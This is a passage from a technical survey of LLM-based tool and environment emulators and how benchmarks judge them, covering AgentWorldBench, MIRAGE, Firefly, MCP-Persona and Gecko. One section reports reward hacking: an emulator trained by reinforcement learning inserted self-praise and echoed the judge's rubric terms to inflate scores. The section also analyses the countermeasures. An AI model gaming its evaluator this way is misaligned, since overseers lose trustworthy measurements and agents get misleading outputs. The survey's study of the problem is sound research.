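The judge compares the emulated output with the real one and gives five marks from 1 to 5:

- **Format:** does the output have the right structure, such as the correct JSON fields or shell prompt?
- **Factuality:** are the stated facts correct, such as file contents and returned values?
- **Consistency:** does the output agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- **Realism:** does it match the real environment's behaviour and style, with plausible values?
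- **Quality:** is it complete, and about as long as the real output?

The benchmark averages the marks and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The published figures fit the formula

score = 100 × (*m* − 1) / 4,

where *m* is the mean of the five marks. An output with a 3 on everything scores 50.

Because the marks are averaged, a plausible output can score well even when it is wrong. Suppose an emulator returns a bank balance of $410 when earlier calls imply $380. If the judge gives the lowest mark for both factuality and consistency and full marks for the rest, *m* is 3.4 and the score is 60, which is higher than any model's average on the benchmark.

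The judge's instructions for the screen-based domains limit this effect. They cap factuality and quality at 2 if the main visible result of an action is wrong, and realism at 3 if factuality or consistency is below 3. If consistency is also 2, a perfectly formatted screen that shows the wrong result scores at most 45.

### What has to match the real output

Unlike EnvSimBench, AgentWorldBench doesn't require every detail to match the real output. Its judge applies a different standard to each of three classes of content:

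| Content | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Exact match | An agent writes a line to a file and reads it back |
| Pre-existing | Right format and plausible | The exact version of a compiler that was already installed |
| Runtime values | Valid format and range | Process number 42731, where the real one was 18204 |

The judge's instructions for the terminal domain treat anything the session has already shown or created as known, even if it existed before the session. The judge still has to find it in the history, which averages about 12,900 tokens in this domain. Tool-call items average 59,300 tokens, largely because they include the definitions of all the tools.

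The standards also differ between domains. For tool calls, names, error messages and the results of running code must match, while live figures may vary within reason and generated identifiers need only look valid. The search instructions don't make these distinctions and require the emulated facts and sources to match those in the real results. An emulator has little chance of predicting which pages a search engine returned on a given day, so low search scores partly reflect a stricter standard and less predictable content.

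### How the Qwen team chose the judge

The Qwen team chose the judge with a Turing test, like the one that people took in StableToolBench. Each candidate model received the history, the agent's action and two outputs in random order, one real and one emulated, and had to pick the real one. An automated process revised the judge's instructions for each domain over many rounds to improve accuracy on this test. The researchers reason that this test and scoring both depend on noticing small differences between a real output and a good imitation.

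That is only partly convincing, because a judge could recognise emulated outputs by their style, such as unusually tidy formatting, and still miss a wrong value. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports neither the judges' accuracy nor a comparison of their scores with human scores.

Tuning a judge can also make it look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on 15 directories of code until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

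Giving the judge the real output should prevent some errors, as an audit of GlobeBench suggests. Saban and colleagues asked people and a model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to rate GlobeBench's correct answers, which came from running the software. On a shared set of about 80 items, all six people gave every answer full marks for consistency with the history. The model gave nine of the answers less than 4 out of 5. In five of those cases, it had recalculated a sum, count or code from the history and got a different result from the software's. A judge that has the real output, labelled as such, doesn't need to do that calculation.

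### Agreement between three judges

Three candidate judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) each scored the predictions of all 16 models in the benchmark's main ranking. Gemini was the most lenient in every domain and GPT-5.2 the strictest. The Qwen team chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate at picking out real outputs.

The judges ranked the models in much the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under two judges, and *n* is the number of models,

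ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A correlation of 1 means two judges ranked the models in the same order. The correlations ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. With 16 models, two rankings that differ only by swapping three separate pairs of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.99. At 0.92, a model's rank typically differs by nearly two places. The judges therefore agree on which models are near the top but may disagree on which one is first.

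The spread of the models' average scores, from 42.88 to 58.71, also makes it easier for the judges to agree, because two models ten points apart are easy to rank. The judges could also agree because they share a bias, for example if all three preferred long, tidy outputs.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it. If GPT-5.2 gives a set of outputs an average of 58, Gemini 3 Flash would give the same outputs a higher average. The benchmark also sets no threshold for accepting an output, so an average of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the outputs were correct. Comparisons between models are more reliable when the same judge scored them all and the gap isn't small.

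### An emulator that praised itself

The Qwen team also used the five marks to train its own emulators with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a high reward. During training, the model learned to insert praise into its emulated outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its marks without making the outputs more accurate. In an agent test, such praise could also give the agent less reason to check whether the operation worked.

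The researchers introduced three countermeasures:

- **Program checks:** for some training items, a program tests the output and gives either the full reward or none. Praise has no effect on it.
- **Content classes:** where the output must match exactly, praise earns no credit.
- **Separate reasoning:** the training code extracts the predicted output and passes only that to the judge, so praise in the model's reasoning can't influence the marks.

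The program checks carry little weight because the reward combines the judge's marks and the program's verdict in a ratio of 9 to 1. Raising the judge's average mark by one is worth 5 points before weighting, and passing the program check is worth 25. If the ratio applies to each output, these become 4.5 and 2.5 points. Removing the reasoning doesn't remove praise from the output itself, where the quoted sentence would appear. The content classes address that case only if the judge applies them correctly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives no figures for how much self-praise remained.

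Other models have learned similar tricks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers used a small Qwen model as the judge while training another model to imitate people in conversation. The trained model began to write overlong replies and reaffirm details for no reason. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training, so rescoring outputs with a different, stronger judge is a useful way to detect them.

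Even a large judge can score predictions too generously. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that a judge with 235 billion parameters gave high scores to a 7-billion-parameter model whose predictions showed no real understanding of the environment.

### Why "could this be real?" failed as a reward

The Qwen team also tried a simpler reward, in which the judge decided whether an output could have come from a real environment. Training with it barely improved the emulator, mainly because the judge rejected too many good outputs. The reward depends more on chance as the emulator improves, because a judge that has to say which output is real can only guess when the emulated and real outputs are identical. A perfect prediction therefore fails about half the time.

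The same question still works for choosing a judge, because lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel out over many pairs. But in training, each verdict pushes the model towards or away from one output. A plausible but wrong output can also earn the reward if the judge misses the error.

In another version, the judge received the real output and two predictions, one from the current model and one from the model before training, and chose the closer match. This worked, but slowly. The reward could only be 0 or 1, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently.

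Training on the five marks was stable, but they improved at different rates. Over 440 steps, the smaller emulator's factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26, the largest proportional gain, but it stayed the lowest mark throughout. Format improved mostly within the first 90 steps, while consistency took about 250. Learning what a tool's output looks like is evidently easier than learning to track what earlier actions changed.

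### Results, including newer models

The larger trained emulator, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, has the highest average at 58.71, followed by GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Long, Chen and colleagues later ran two newer models on four of the domains with the same judge (*From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, 2026). The table shows their scores next to the best score in the Qwen team's results.

| Domain | Best score | Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
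|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 | – | – |
| Search | 37.82 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | – | – |
| Terminal | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.76 | 60.65 |
| Software engineering | 68.49 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 65.87 | 63.50 |
| Android | 61.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.80 | 57.25 |
| Web | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.23 | 52.50 |
| Desktop | 70.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – |

The newer models score only slightly higher than the older ones. Across the four domains, GPT-5.4 averages 57.9, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 59.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 averages 59.9.

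Factuality gets the lowest of the five scores from all three of the Qwen team's judges, and it is still the lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol. On web pages, for example, that model scores 92.8 for format and 37.6 for factuality, so its average of 54.23 is not close to either score.

Some of the missing facts are in recordings of earlier runs. Long and colleagues built a system that extracts rules and examples from such recordings, looks them up before each prediction and keeps a record of the current state. On terminal items, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's factuality score from 41.7 to 50.5 and its average score from 55.76 to 65.42, a far larger gain than moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol gave.

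Qwen-AgentWorld-397B leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.46 points, which is less than 0.02 of a mark, and the Qwen team gives no margin of error. When Long and colleagues compared their system with ordinary prompting, the 95% margins were between 1.8 and 2.9 points in each domain. If margins were similar in all seven domains, the margin on the overall average would be about 0.9 points, twice the lead. The average counts every domain equally, and counting every turn equally would widen the lead to about 0.9 points.

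Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.93 on tool calls, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 69.90. The paper doesn't explain the drop, which may have decided first place. If Opus 4.8 had matched its predecessor on tool calls, its overall average would have been 58.73 and it would have come first.

Another reason for caution is that the makers of the top model also built the benchmark. They drew the training data and the test items from separate sources, but they trained the model on the same five-part rubric that the benchmark uses. The general-purpose models had no such training. Training raised the larger model's average from 54.74 to 58.71 and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld-35B's from 47.73 to 56.39. On tool calls, the larger model didn't improve (68.31 before, 68.24 after).

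### Checks by program

The Qwen team reports a separate test in which programs check whether an emulator follows special instructions (such as making a command fail in a specified way), returns an error when the real environment would, and stays consistent with changes made many turns earlier. The researchers chose turns where the history largely determines the right output and wrote a program to check each one.

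These checks aren't fully independent of the judge. The researchers kept only the cases where the program's verdicts agreed with labels based on the rubric, and they used a model judge to filter out wrong outputs that might fool a program. Even so, the ranking changes:

| Model | Judge's average score | Program checks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 72.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 70.72 |
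| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.04 | 67.57 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.71 | 67.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 54.74 | 60.04 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 56.39 | 57.28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 47.73 | 48.21 |

The paper's text ranks Qwen-AgentWorld-397B second on these checks, but its figures place the model fourth. The smaller model falls much further, from 5th of 16 under the judge to 12th of 15 on the program checks. These drops would be expected if training on the rubric had partly taught the models what the judge rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because training also raised the pass rate on the program checks, by 7 points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller one.

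The two measures diverge most clearly on search. Training raised the judge's search score for the larger model from 30.81 to 37.82 but lowered the model's pass rate on the search checks from 63.5% to 59.0%. The smaller model improved on both measures.

The checks also cast doubt on the judge's high marks for consistency. All three candidate judges placed consistency among the two strongest of the five criteria. But in the terminal domain, GPT-5.4 passed 88.7% of the checks on errors and only 53.7% of those that depend on earlier changes, and no model passed more than 56.1% of the latter. The judge marks consistency on every turn, including many where nothing earlier matters, while the programs test only turns that depend on what came before. SimSAT's overall validity rate had the same weakness.

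### Results from outside the Qwen team

GlobeBench is a test that the Qwen team didn't design. Saban and colleagues found that Qwen-AgentWorld-35B passed 14.46% of its items, ranking 15th of 20 models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.04%, although the two models are only 0.2 points apart on AgentWorldBench. They didn't test the model as it was before the Qwen team trained it, so their result doesn't show how much the training helped. They also didn't test the 397-billion-parameter version.

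An emulator's errors can't build up in either benchmark, because each item covers only one turn. Long and colleagues tested whole runs in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Their agent completed 93% of 100 tasks in the real game and 97% when a prompted model emulated it. When they replayed the actions from the emulated runs in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one run, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The emulator's output showed the object in place, and all its later outputs were consistent with that error. With the system that uses recordings and tracks the state, the agent completed 88% of the tasks in emulation and 85% on replay.

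## MIRAGE, Firefly and MCP-Persona: emulators given source code or recorded responses

Long and colleagues' emulator became far more reliable once it could look up recordings of earlier runs. Three other projects from 2026 give an emulator real material to work from. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) supplies the real service's source code. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores real responses and reuses them. In *MCP-Persona*, a language model studies recorded calls and writes programs that imitate the tools. Each project uses its own check, so their headline rates are not comparable.

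### MIRAGE: what counts as a pass

MIRAGE is for testing ordinary software. Many online systems consist of small services that call each other. In a web shop, for example, the order service calls the payment service. A developer who has changed the order service may want to test it without starting all the others, so MIRAGE replaces them with an emulator. The emulator is prompted with each request as it arrives, along with the earlier requests and responses from the same test.

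Zhang used 14 pairs of services, in each of which one service calls the other. Six pairs come from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop by Google, and five from Sock Shop, a similar one by Weaveworks. The other three come from an order system that Zhang wrote with deliberately awkward behaviour, such as access tokens that expire. The services are small and are not a random sample. The two shops' code is public, so a model may know it from training, but the results on Zhang's unpublished system follow the same pattern.

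The 110 test scenarios are short series of calls. Each runs once against the real service and once against the emulator. To pass, the emulator must return:

- the right status code for every call, such as 404 for "not found"
- the same fields as the real response, including nested ones, with the same types
- values that the real service could have returned.

Rules, two model judges or a person check the values. The judges come from a different model family than the emulator and are given the real response. Both must accept a value.

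The emulator passed an average of 93% of scenarios with the source code and 18% without it, averaged over the 14 pairs. The table counts every scenario equally, which gives 92% and 18%. "Structure" covers the first two requirements.

| Material in the prompt | Structure right (%) | Full pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, caller's code and traffic summary | 98 | 92 |
| Source code only | 97 | 75 |
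| Caller's code, traffic summary and example responses | 77 | 40 |
| Caller's code and traffic summary | 33 | 18 |
| Caller's code only | 35 | 16 |
| Traffic summary only | 18 | 7 |

The traffic summary lists how often each kind of request led to each status code, but it contains no response text. An emulator without the source code therefore has to guess most field names, as the prompted models did with RapidAPI's tools.

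### Why source code helps so much

Source code contains rules that may never show up in recorded traffic. Online Boutique's payment service accepts only Visa and Mastercard. In a test with an American Express card, the emulator applied that rule from the code and rejected the payment. A replay tool, which returns the closest recorded response, accepted it because every recorded payment had succeeded.

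Older methods rarely passed the full check. Replay and pattern mining, which infers rules from recorded traffic, passed at most 1% of scenarios. A third method, which adapts real recorded responses to new requests, passed 7%. The 1% is a harsh measure of replay because, in an earlier version of the paper, replay got the status codes right in 62% of scenarios but used placeholder text for the rest of the response. The 7% is a fairer comparison because that method had real response text to work with.

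Zhang also designed the scenarios to include errors and edge cases missing from the recordings. In 38 of the 110 scenarios, the result depends on error handling or on a rule in the code, and the third method passed none of these. Such scenarios suit MIRAGE's purpose, since developers run these tests to find unusual failures, but replay would do better on everyday requests.

Adding information helped more than using a stronger model. Of the 90 scenarios that failed without source code, two stronger models fixed only 11. Zhang then added one example response for each kind of request, with the changing values removed. With these examples, the responses had the right structure in 56 of the other 79 scenarios. Full passes rose less, from 18% to 40%, or about 24 more scenarios, which is still roughly twice as many as the stronger models fixed.

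The choice of model did matter when the source code was available. Two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, passed 72% and 73% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet passed 92%. Without the code, the two cheaper models passed 6% and 7%.

### How far the 93% goes

The emulators that Liu and colleagues tested also had the source code, and they still got most state changes wrong. MIRAGE checks only what the caller receives, so a mistake in the state counts only if a later response reveals it. Scenarios average about 1.7 calls, so there are few later responses. If errors were independent, a 93% pass rate would mean about 96% of individual responses were right, which is close to SimSAT's validity rate.

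The services were also small enough to fit in a prompt. MIRAGE cuts off the source code after 8,000 characters (perhaps 200 lines), and many real services are far longer.

The pass rate depends heavily on how strict the check is. The earlier version of the paper compared only the top-level fields, without checking values, and reported that the emulator without source code had the right structure in 75% of scenarios, compared with 33% in the current version. The earlier version also told the emulator which calls were coming, but this made little difference in the configurations where Zhang tested it.

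A strict check can also understate how useful an emulator is. Zhang ran the order system's own tests in eight scenarios, once with real services and once with emulated ones. The emulator with source code led to the same outcome as the real services in all eight. In the earlier version, the emulator without source code did too, even though most of its responses would fail the current check. A missing field does not affect an order service that reads only whether a payment succeeded. Eight scenarios are too few to settle this, since the Wilson interval for 8 out of 8 runs from 68% to 100%.

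### Firefly: answering from a store of real outputs

Firefly produces training tasks for agents. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore real online tools and recorded every call and its output. A model then wrote tasks whose answers appear in those outputs, such as finding whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years.

The agents that attempt these tasks never call the live tools. If a call is identical to a recorded one, the agent gets the recorded output. Otherwise a language model, normally a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, receives the most similar recorded calls. If it judges one of them equivalent to the new call, for instance when a search term is plural in one and singular in the other, it returns the recorded output. If only a detail differs, such as a request for CSV instead of JSON, it writes a new response. If the new call means something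 different from all the recorded ones, it returns an error.

The table covers 124,765 calls from 16 evaluations. The last column leaves out the errors.

| Outcome | Share of all calls (%) | Share of delivered responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an identical call | 33.1 | 50.7 |
| Output of a call judged equivalent | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| Response written by the model | 13.8 | 21.1 |
| Error | 34.7 | – |

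Lu and colleagues compared the delivered responses with the store byte by byte and found that 78.9% were exact copies of real outputs (the sum of the first two rows in the last column). These copies made up 51.5% of the responses to all calls.

### What byte identity proves

If the emulator's output exactly matches a recorded response, a real tool once returned that text, so the emulator can't have hallucinated a field or got the format wrong. But the text may still be the wrong response to the agent's call.

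Of the delivered responses, 28.2% were recorded from a different call that the model judged equivalent to the agent's. If an agent asked for hotels in Paris, France, and the model accepted a recorded search for Paris, Texas, the agent would receive real tool output that didn't answer its request. Lu and colleagues don't report how often these judgments are wrong. Sending both calls to the live tool and comparing the responses would measure this.

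A copied response can also be out of date, which *ToolCaching* (2026) gives as one reason why storing every tool's results is infeasible. Old outputs are partly an advantage for Firefly, because each task's correct answer comes from one particular response, and an agent that received today's share price would be marked wrong. The store therefore ranks the task's own recorded calls ahead of others. Calls outside that set may date from another day, and an agent that combines Monday's share price with Friday's exchange rate can get a total that was not correct on any day.

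The most serious problem is that the state can change between identical calls, as it does between the two `show_cart` calls in the food-delivery app. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) solves this by reusing a response only if the agent's entire sequence of calls so far matches a recorded one. The comparison can skip calls that someone has labelled as changing nothing. This method works in a sandbox, where only the agent changes anything, but it would not be safe for a live mailbox, where new messages can arrive between calls.

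Firefly avoids the problem by excluding every server that remembers earlier calls or requires a login. Lu and colleagues found about 3,000 servers, of which roughly 900 offered any tools, and kept 240. Firefly's results therefore don't apply to tools that manage carts, mailboxes or bank accounts.

### Written responses and errors

For the responses that the model wrote itself, Lu and colleagues report only whether they are valid JSON. Of the 5,270 that looked like JSON, 34 (0.65%) failed to parse. The model wrote about 17,200 responses, so this test covers fewer than a third of them. It is also easy to pass, because a response with the wrong share price can still be valid JSON.

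More than a third of all calls ended in an error. Lu and colleagues chose this because an error is less misleading than an invented fact. But some of those calls were probably valid, and the real tool would have returned a result.

They argue that the errors fall mostly on bad calls. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed in a major way from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful attempts. This pattern would also appear if the errors caused some of the failures. An agent that takes a valid but unrecorded route gets an error and fails, which adds to the unusual calls counted in failed attempts. Trying a sample of the rejected calls on the live tools would distinguish the two explanations.

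Scores also depend somewhat on which model resolves the near matches. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over both this task and the grading of answers, the trained agent's success rate rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points across 15 stages of training. Because both changed at once, it is unknown how much of the difference came from the emulator.

A task can be wrong even when its tool outputs are real. Human annotators checked 50 tasks that had passed Firefly's filter and found 10 in which the tool outputs did not support every part of the recorded answer.

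### MCP-Persona: rebuilding the state first

Firefly leaves out personal apps. For *MCP-Persona*, researchers set up 12 servers for such apps by hand, with test accounts. They recorded valid and deliberately faulty calls, along with the real responses. A language model then wrote a Python program for each tool, based on the tool's input format and these examples. The programs share stored state, so a new calendar event is still there at the next call. They respond to an agent's calls without using a language model.

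The fidelity test covers the 14 tools of Lark, a workplace app with chats, contacts and calendars. The researchers took 50 recorded calls, 25 successful and 25 failed, and sent the same arguments to the imitation.

For each call, the researchers first rebuilt the state the real app was in when the call was recorded. Suppose a recorded call successfully added a meeting to a calendar. If the imitation's data does not include that calendar, a correct program will return an error, as the real tool would with the same data, but the test would count it as a mistake. Conversely, a call that failed in the real app because a calendar was missing can succeed if the imitation has one. With the state rebuilt, any remaining difference should come from the program.

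The researchers had to infer the rebuilt state from the recording itself, which limits what the test shows. If the recorded response lists five members of a chat, those five go into the rebuilt state, and the program only has to find them and format them correctly. The result therefore shows how well the programs work when they have the right data, much as EnvSimBench tests emulators that start with a perfect record of the state.

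The baseline was an imitation built from the documentation alone, without any recorded calls.

| Result | Documentation only | With recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted (of 25) | 12 | 23 |
| Invalid calls rejected (of 25) | 17 | 24 |
| Agreement on success or failure | 58% | 94% |
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The 95% interval is 44% to 71% for the baseline's 58%, and 84% to 98% for the 94%. The baseline may therefore be no better than a program that accepts every call, which would score 50%. The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls, which the researchers attribute to restrictions it had made up.

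A model judged whether each response was a success, because Lark's own status flags are unreliable. A response's outer flag can indicate success even when the response contains a nested error code. An emulator that relied on that flag would have learned from such a recording to treat a failed call as a success.

### Why generic errors gave the baseline away

Documentation often explains how to call a tool correctly but gives little detail about what happens when a call is incorrect. The baseline therefore returned generic error messages, while the real server returned its own codes in a nested format. For example, the baseline might return "Invalid calendar ID" instead of a numbered code inside a larger record.

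One of the text measures, TF-IDF, gives extra weight to rare terms, so it detects missing codes particularly well. The baseline scored 0.21 on it, and the programs based on recorded calls scored 0.74. A missing code can also affect an agent. If the agent has learned to look up the right calendar after a certain code, a generic message doesn't give it that cue.

*MCP-Persona* does not say whether the 50 test calls were separate from the recordings used to write the programs. If they overlap, the programs may partly reproduce examples the model had already read, and the error codes would be the easiest part to copy. The test also covers only 14 of the benchmark's 78 personal tools.

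### More real material, fewer tools

The projects that check most closely against real systems tend to cover the fewest systems. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) wrote working imitations of five services, including Gmail and Slack, and compared them with responses recorded from real accounts. The comparison exposed 11 recurring types of bug and 65 quirks of the real services, even though the imitations were ordinary programs built to match those services. At the other extreme, the emulator in *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) works from a tool's input format and a handwritten card for its category, such as email or calendars, with a few examples.

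| Project | Real material needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ClawsBench | Responses recorded from real accounts | 5 services |
| MCP-Persona | Recorded calls from test accounts set up by hand | 12 personal-app servers |
| MIRAGE | Source code of each service | 14 services |
| Firefly | Recorded outputs for each tool | 993 tools, none with logins or memory |
| C-World | Input formats and a few examples per category | 5,571 tools |

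C-World has wide coverage, but the evidence supporting it is weaker. Xi and colleagues report that agents rank in much the same order with the emulator as with the real tools, with a correlation of 0.883. For the nine models they evaluated, that would mean a model's rank typically shifts by slightly more than one place. The correlation doesn't measure how many of the emulator's individual responses were correct.

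Recording is also expensive at scale. Firefly's exploration and task writing cost about $47,000, and the result still excludes every tool that needs an account.

A different drawback of source code is that anyone who has it can usually run the real service instead of emulating it. Zhang argues for emulation because starting the real services takes minutes and more memory. Researchers don't have that choice when a tool has shut down or belongs to another company. For those tools, MIRAGE's finding about a single example response may be the most practical, since an old log or help page may still contain one.

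## Gecko and proxy-state evaluation: does emulation change the verdict on task success?

Testers often care less about each emulated response than about the final verdict on whether the agent solved its task. An emulator can make a mistake that doesn't change this verdict. In the food-delivery task, suppose the agent correctly removes the ribeye and the salmon, but the emulator returns a final cart that still shows the old tax. The agent still passes despite the emulator's error.

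A single emulator error can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the agent removes only the ribeye, but the emulator also leaves the salmon out of the final cart. A judge that reads this cart will pass an agent that did half the job. If the emulator instead rejects a valid call to remove the salmon, a competent agent might give up and fail.

Similar pass rates with real and emulated tools, like those in the MirrorAPI study, don't rule out changed verdicts on individual tasks, because wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out in an average. A stricter check compares the two verdicts on each task.

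### How Gecko rehearses a task

Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task with emulated tools before it uses the real ones. If a rehearsal fails, the agent gets feedback and tries again. If one succeeds, its plan goes into the prompt for the real attempt.

An ordinary program first checks each call against the specification. A language model then looks for errors that can be found only by reading the tool's description, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool needs the stock ticker AAPL. The researchers tested both checks on calls that GPT-4o wrote for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. The checks accepted every correct call and caught every format error, but only 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, depending on the model. The researchers instruct the model to accept an argument when in doubt, which probably helps explain why the checks accepted every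 correct call but missed some errors in meaning.

The emulator then generates a response based on the call, the specification and a record of the state. It is prompted to let a write operation succeed unless that would contradict the recorded state. If the real tool would refuse the call for a reason missing from the record, the rehearsal will wrongly show the call succeeding.

After each response, a model updates the record. For example, "apples in cart: 3" becomes "apples in cart: 2" when the agent removes one. Finally, a model judge turns the task into a checklist and compares each item with the record, the calls and the responses.

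### Judging the same solutions twice

The researchers had no reference responses for the emulator, so they tested it indirectly. They took GPT-4o's solutions to multi-turn BFCL tasks, whose tools are working programs. BFCL's own evaluator labelled each solution a success or a failure. Gecko's judge then graded the same solutions twice, once with the real tool outputs and once with emulated ones.

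The true positive rate is the share of actual successes that the judge passes. The true negative rate is the share of actual failures that it rejects.

| Outputs the judge saw | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real tools | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Emulated tools | 91.3% | 87.5% |

*Gecko* doesn't report how many solutions the judge graded. The smallest number of successful solutions that fits both 96.7% and 91.3% is 92, of which the judge would have passed 89 with real tools and 84 with emulated ones. With a sample that small, the drop could be due to chance. Even if only five verdicts changed, all in the same direction, that would happen about one time in 16 if changes in either direction were equally likely.

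The 87.5% could be based on as few as 8 failures. GPT-4o solves 61% of these tasks, so 92 successes would mean roughly 59 failures. The closest number of failures that can produce 87.5% is 56, which gives a 95% interval of 76% to 94%.

The equal true negative rates suggest that emulation didn't make the judge much more lenient towards failed solutions, but they don't show that it caught the same failures both times. The judge may also have caught many failures without relying on the tool outputs, because a missing or wrong call is visible in the agent's actions. In 16 of the 28 multi-round tasks that GPT-4o solved only after rehearsing, the original attempt had an incomplete plan.

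A bigger limitation is that the agent's calls were fixed, so an emulator's error couldn't affect what the agent did next. When Long and colleagues let an agent play their household game with a prompted emulator, almost none of the runs that succeeded there also succeeded when replayed in the real game.

Replays have gone better with trained emulators. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues calculated a consistency ratio, which measures how well action sequences from the emulated environment work in the real one. Their fine-tuned emulators scored 96%, 91% and 92% in three text-based environments. In a more open-ended environment, the ratio was 56% for a GPT-4o agent and rose to nearly 100% when the run began with real search results.

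*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) suggests a test between these two, which checks whether the agent makes the same decision after the emulated response as after the real one. By this test, the old tax in the cart would usually be harmless, but a false rejection would not.

### What these rates do to an agent's score

If an agent really succeeds on a share *p* of tasks, the judge will report a pass rate of

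*r* = TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*),

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The table applies Gecko's rates to three agents, assuming that the rates are the same for each.

| Real success rate | Reported, real tools | Reported, emulated tools | Emulated passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 28% | 35% |
| 61% | 64% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 88% | 83% | 1% |

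In the middle row, the emulated score is right only because the two kinds of error cancel out. The gap between the weakest and strongest agents shrinks from 70 points to 55, and more than a third of the weakest agent's passes are false.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the share in the last column the false clearance risk and measures it for smart-home simulators, which are ordinary programs. One simulator passed all 240 trials in which an agent switched lights, but a camera recorded failures lasting less than a second in 42 of them. A check made after the lights had settled would have missed these failures, so the risk also depends on what counts as success and when someone checks.

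Gecko's effect on real tasks is further evidence that its verdicts are informative. Rehearsal raised GPT-4o's success rate on the BFCL tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%. When the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that passed any plan containing a tool call, the rate was only 61.5%.

The benefit is smaller when the emulator has to make up substitutes for real data. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents on shop orders and flight bookings held in a database that the agent can't see directly. GPT-5-mini's average success rate was 65.3% without rehearsal, 67.4% when Gecko emulated every tool, and 71.8% when Gecko emulated only the writes and lookups went to the real database. Emulating the lookups therefore lost about two thirds of the gain.

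### Proxy-state evaluation

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, by researchers at PayPal, describes a way to grade agents on the final state without building a database. Someone first writes a scenario, and each model receives only part of it:

| Part of the scenario | Models that receive it |
|---|---|
| The user's goal and facts about the user | Emulated user, judges |
| Facts about the system, such as balances and orders | Tool emulators, state tracker, judges |
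| Expected final state and expected agent behaviour | Judges |

For example, if the user wants to add $100 to a balance and the system facts include a valid source of funds, the expected final balance is $100 higher.

After each tool call, the state tracker reads the transcript so far and infers the current state, which the researchers call the proxy state. It starts from the whole transcript each time, so an error in one update doesn't automatically carry over to the next. A write operation changes the proxy state only if the tool's response indicates success. The tool emulators read the proxy state before they generate their next response.

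One judge compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with what the scenario expects. It returns one of three results: the agent completed the goal, the user caused a failure, or the agent caused a failure. None of these results covers a failure that a tool emulator caused, so such a failure would probably count against the agent.

A second judge looks for hallucinations. It checks the emulated tools' responses against the system facts and the agent's request. It also checks the emulated user's messages against the user's goal, the facts about the user and what the agent said.

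### Hallucination rates

The second judge found tool hallucinations in 1.33% of conversations and user hallucinations in 0.67%. The tests used 51 scenarios, evidently with several runs of each. The tool hallucination rate has a standard error of 0.53 points, about what 470 independent conversations would give, so 1.33% is probably about six conversations.

These rates are very low for whole conversations, but this judge checks only for unsupported information, whereas SimSAT's checked for many kinds of error. For example, this judge would not count it as an error if an emulator left an order out of a list, because the emulator would have added nothing unsupported.

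The rule against inventing facts can also make responses less realistic. In a conversation the researchers published, a search for running shoes returns "n/a" for the merchant's name and the product link, both of which a working shop would normally supply.

The low rates also depend on detailed scenarios. When the researchers randomly removed system facts, tool hallucinations rose steadily with the share removed. Removing facts about the user had the same effect on user hallucinations. This is some evidence that the judge can detect hallucinations, since it flagged more when the emulators had more gaps to fill. It also means 1.33% is a poor predictor of how the same emulators would do with a hastily written scenario.

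The tool hallucination rate rose to 3.61%, with a standard error of 0.88 points, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-5 as the state tracker. The researchers attribute the rise to errors in the proxy state, which the tool emulators read.

The main tests used an emulated user who states every requirement at the start. Emulated users who were confused about the process hallucinated in 1.87% of conversations, and those who left out key information hallucinated in 2.75%.

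### Agreement with human experts

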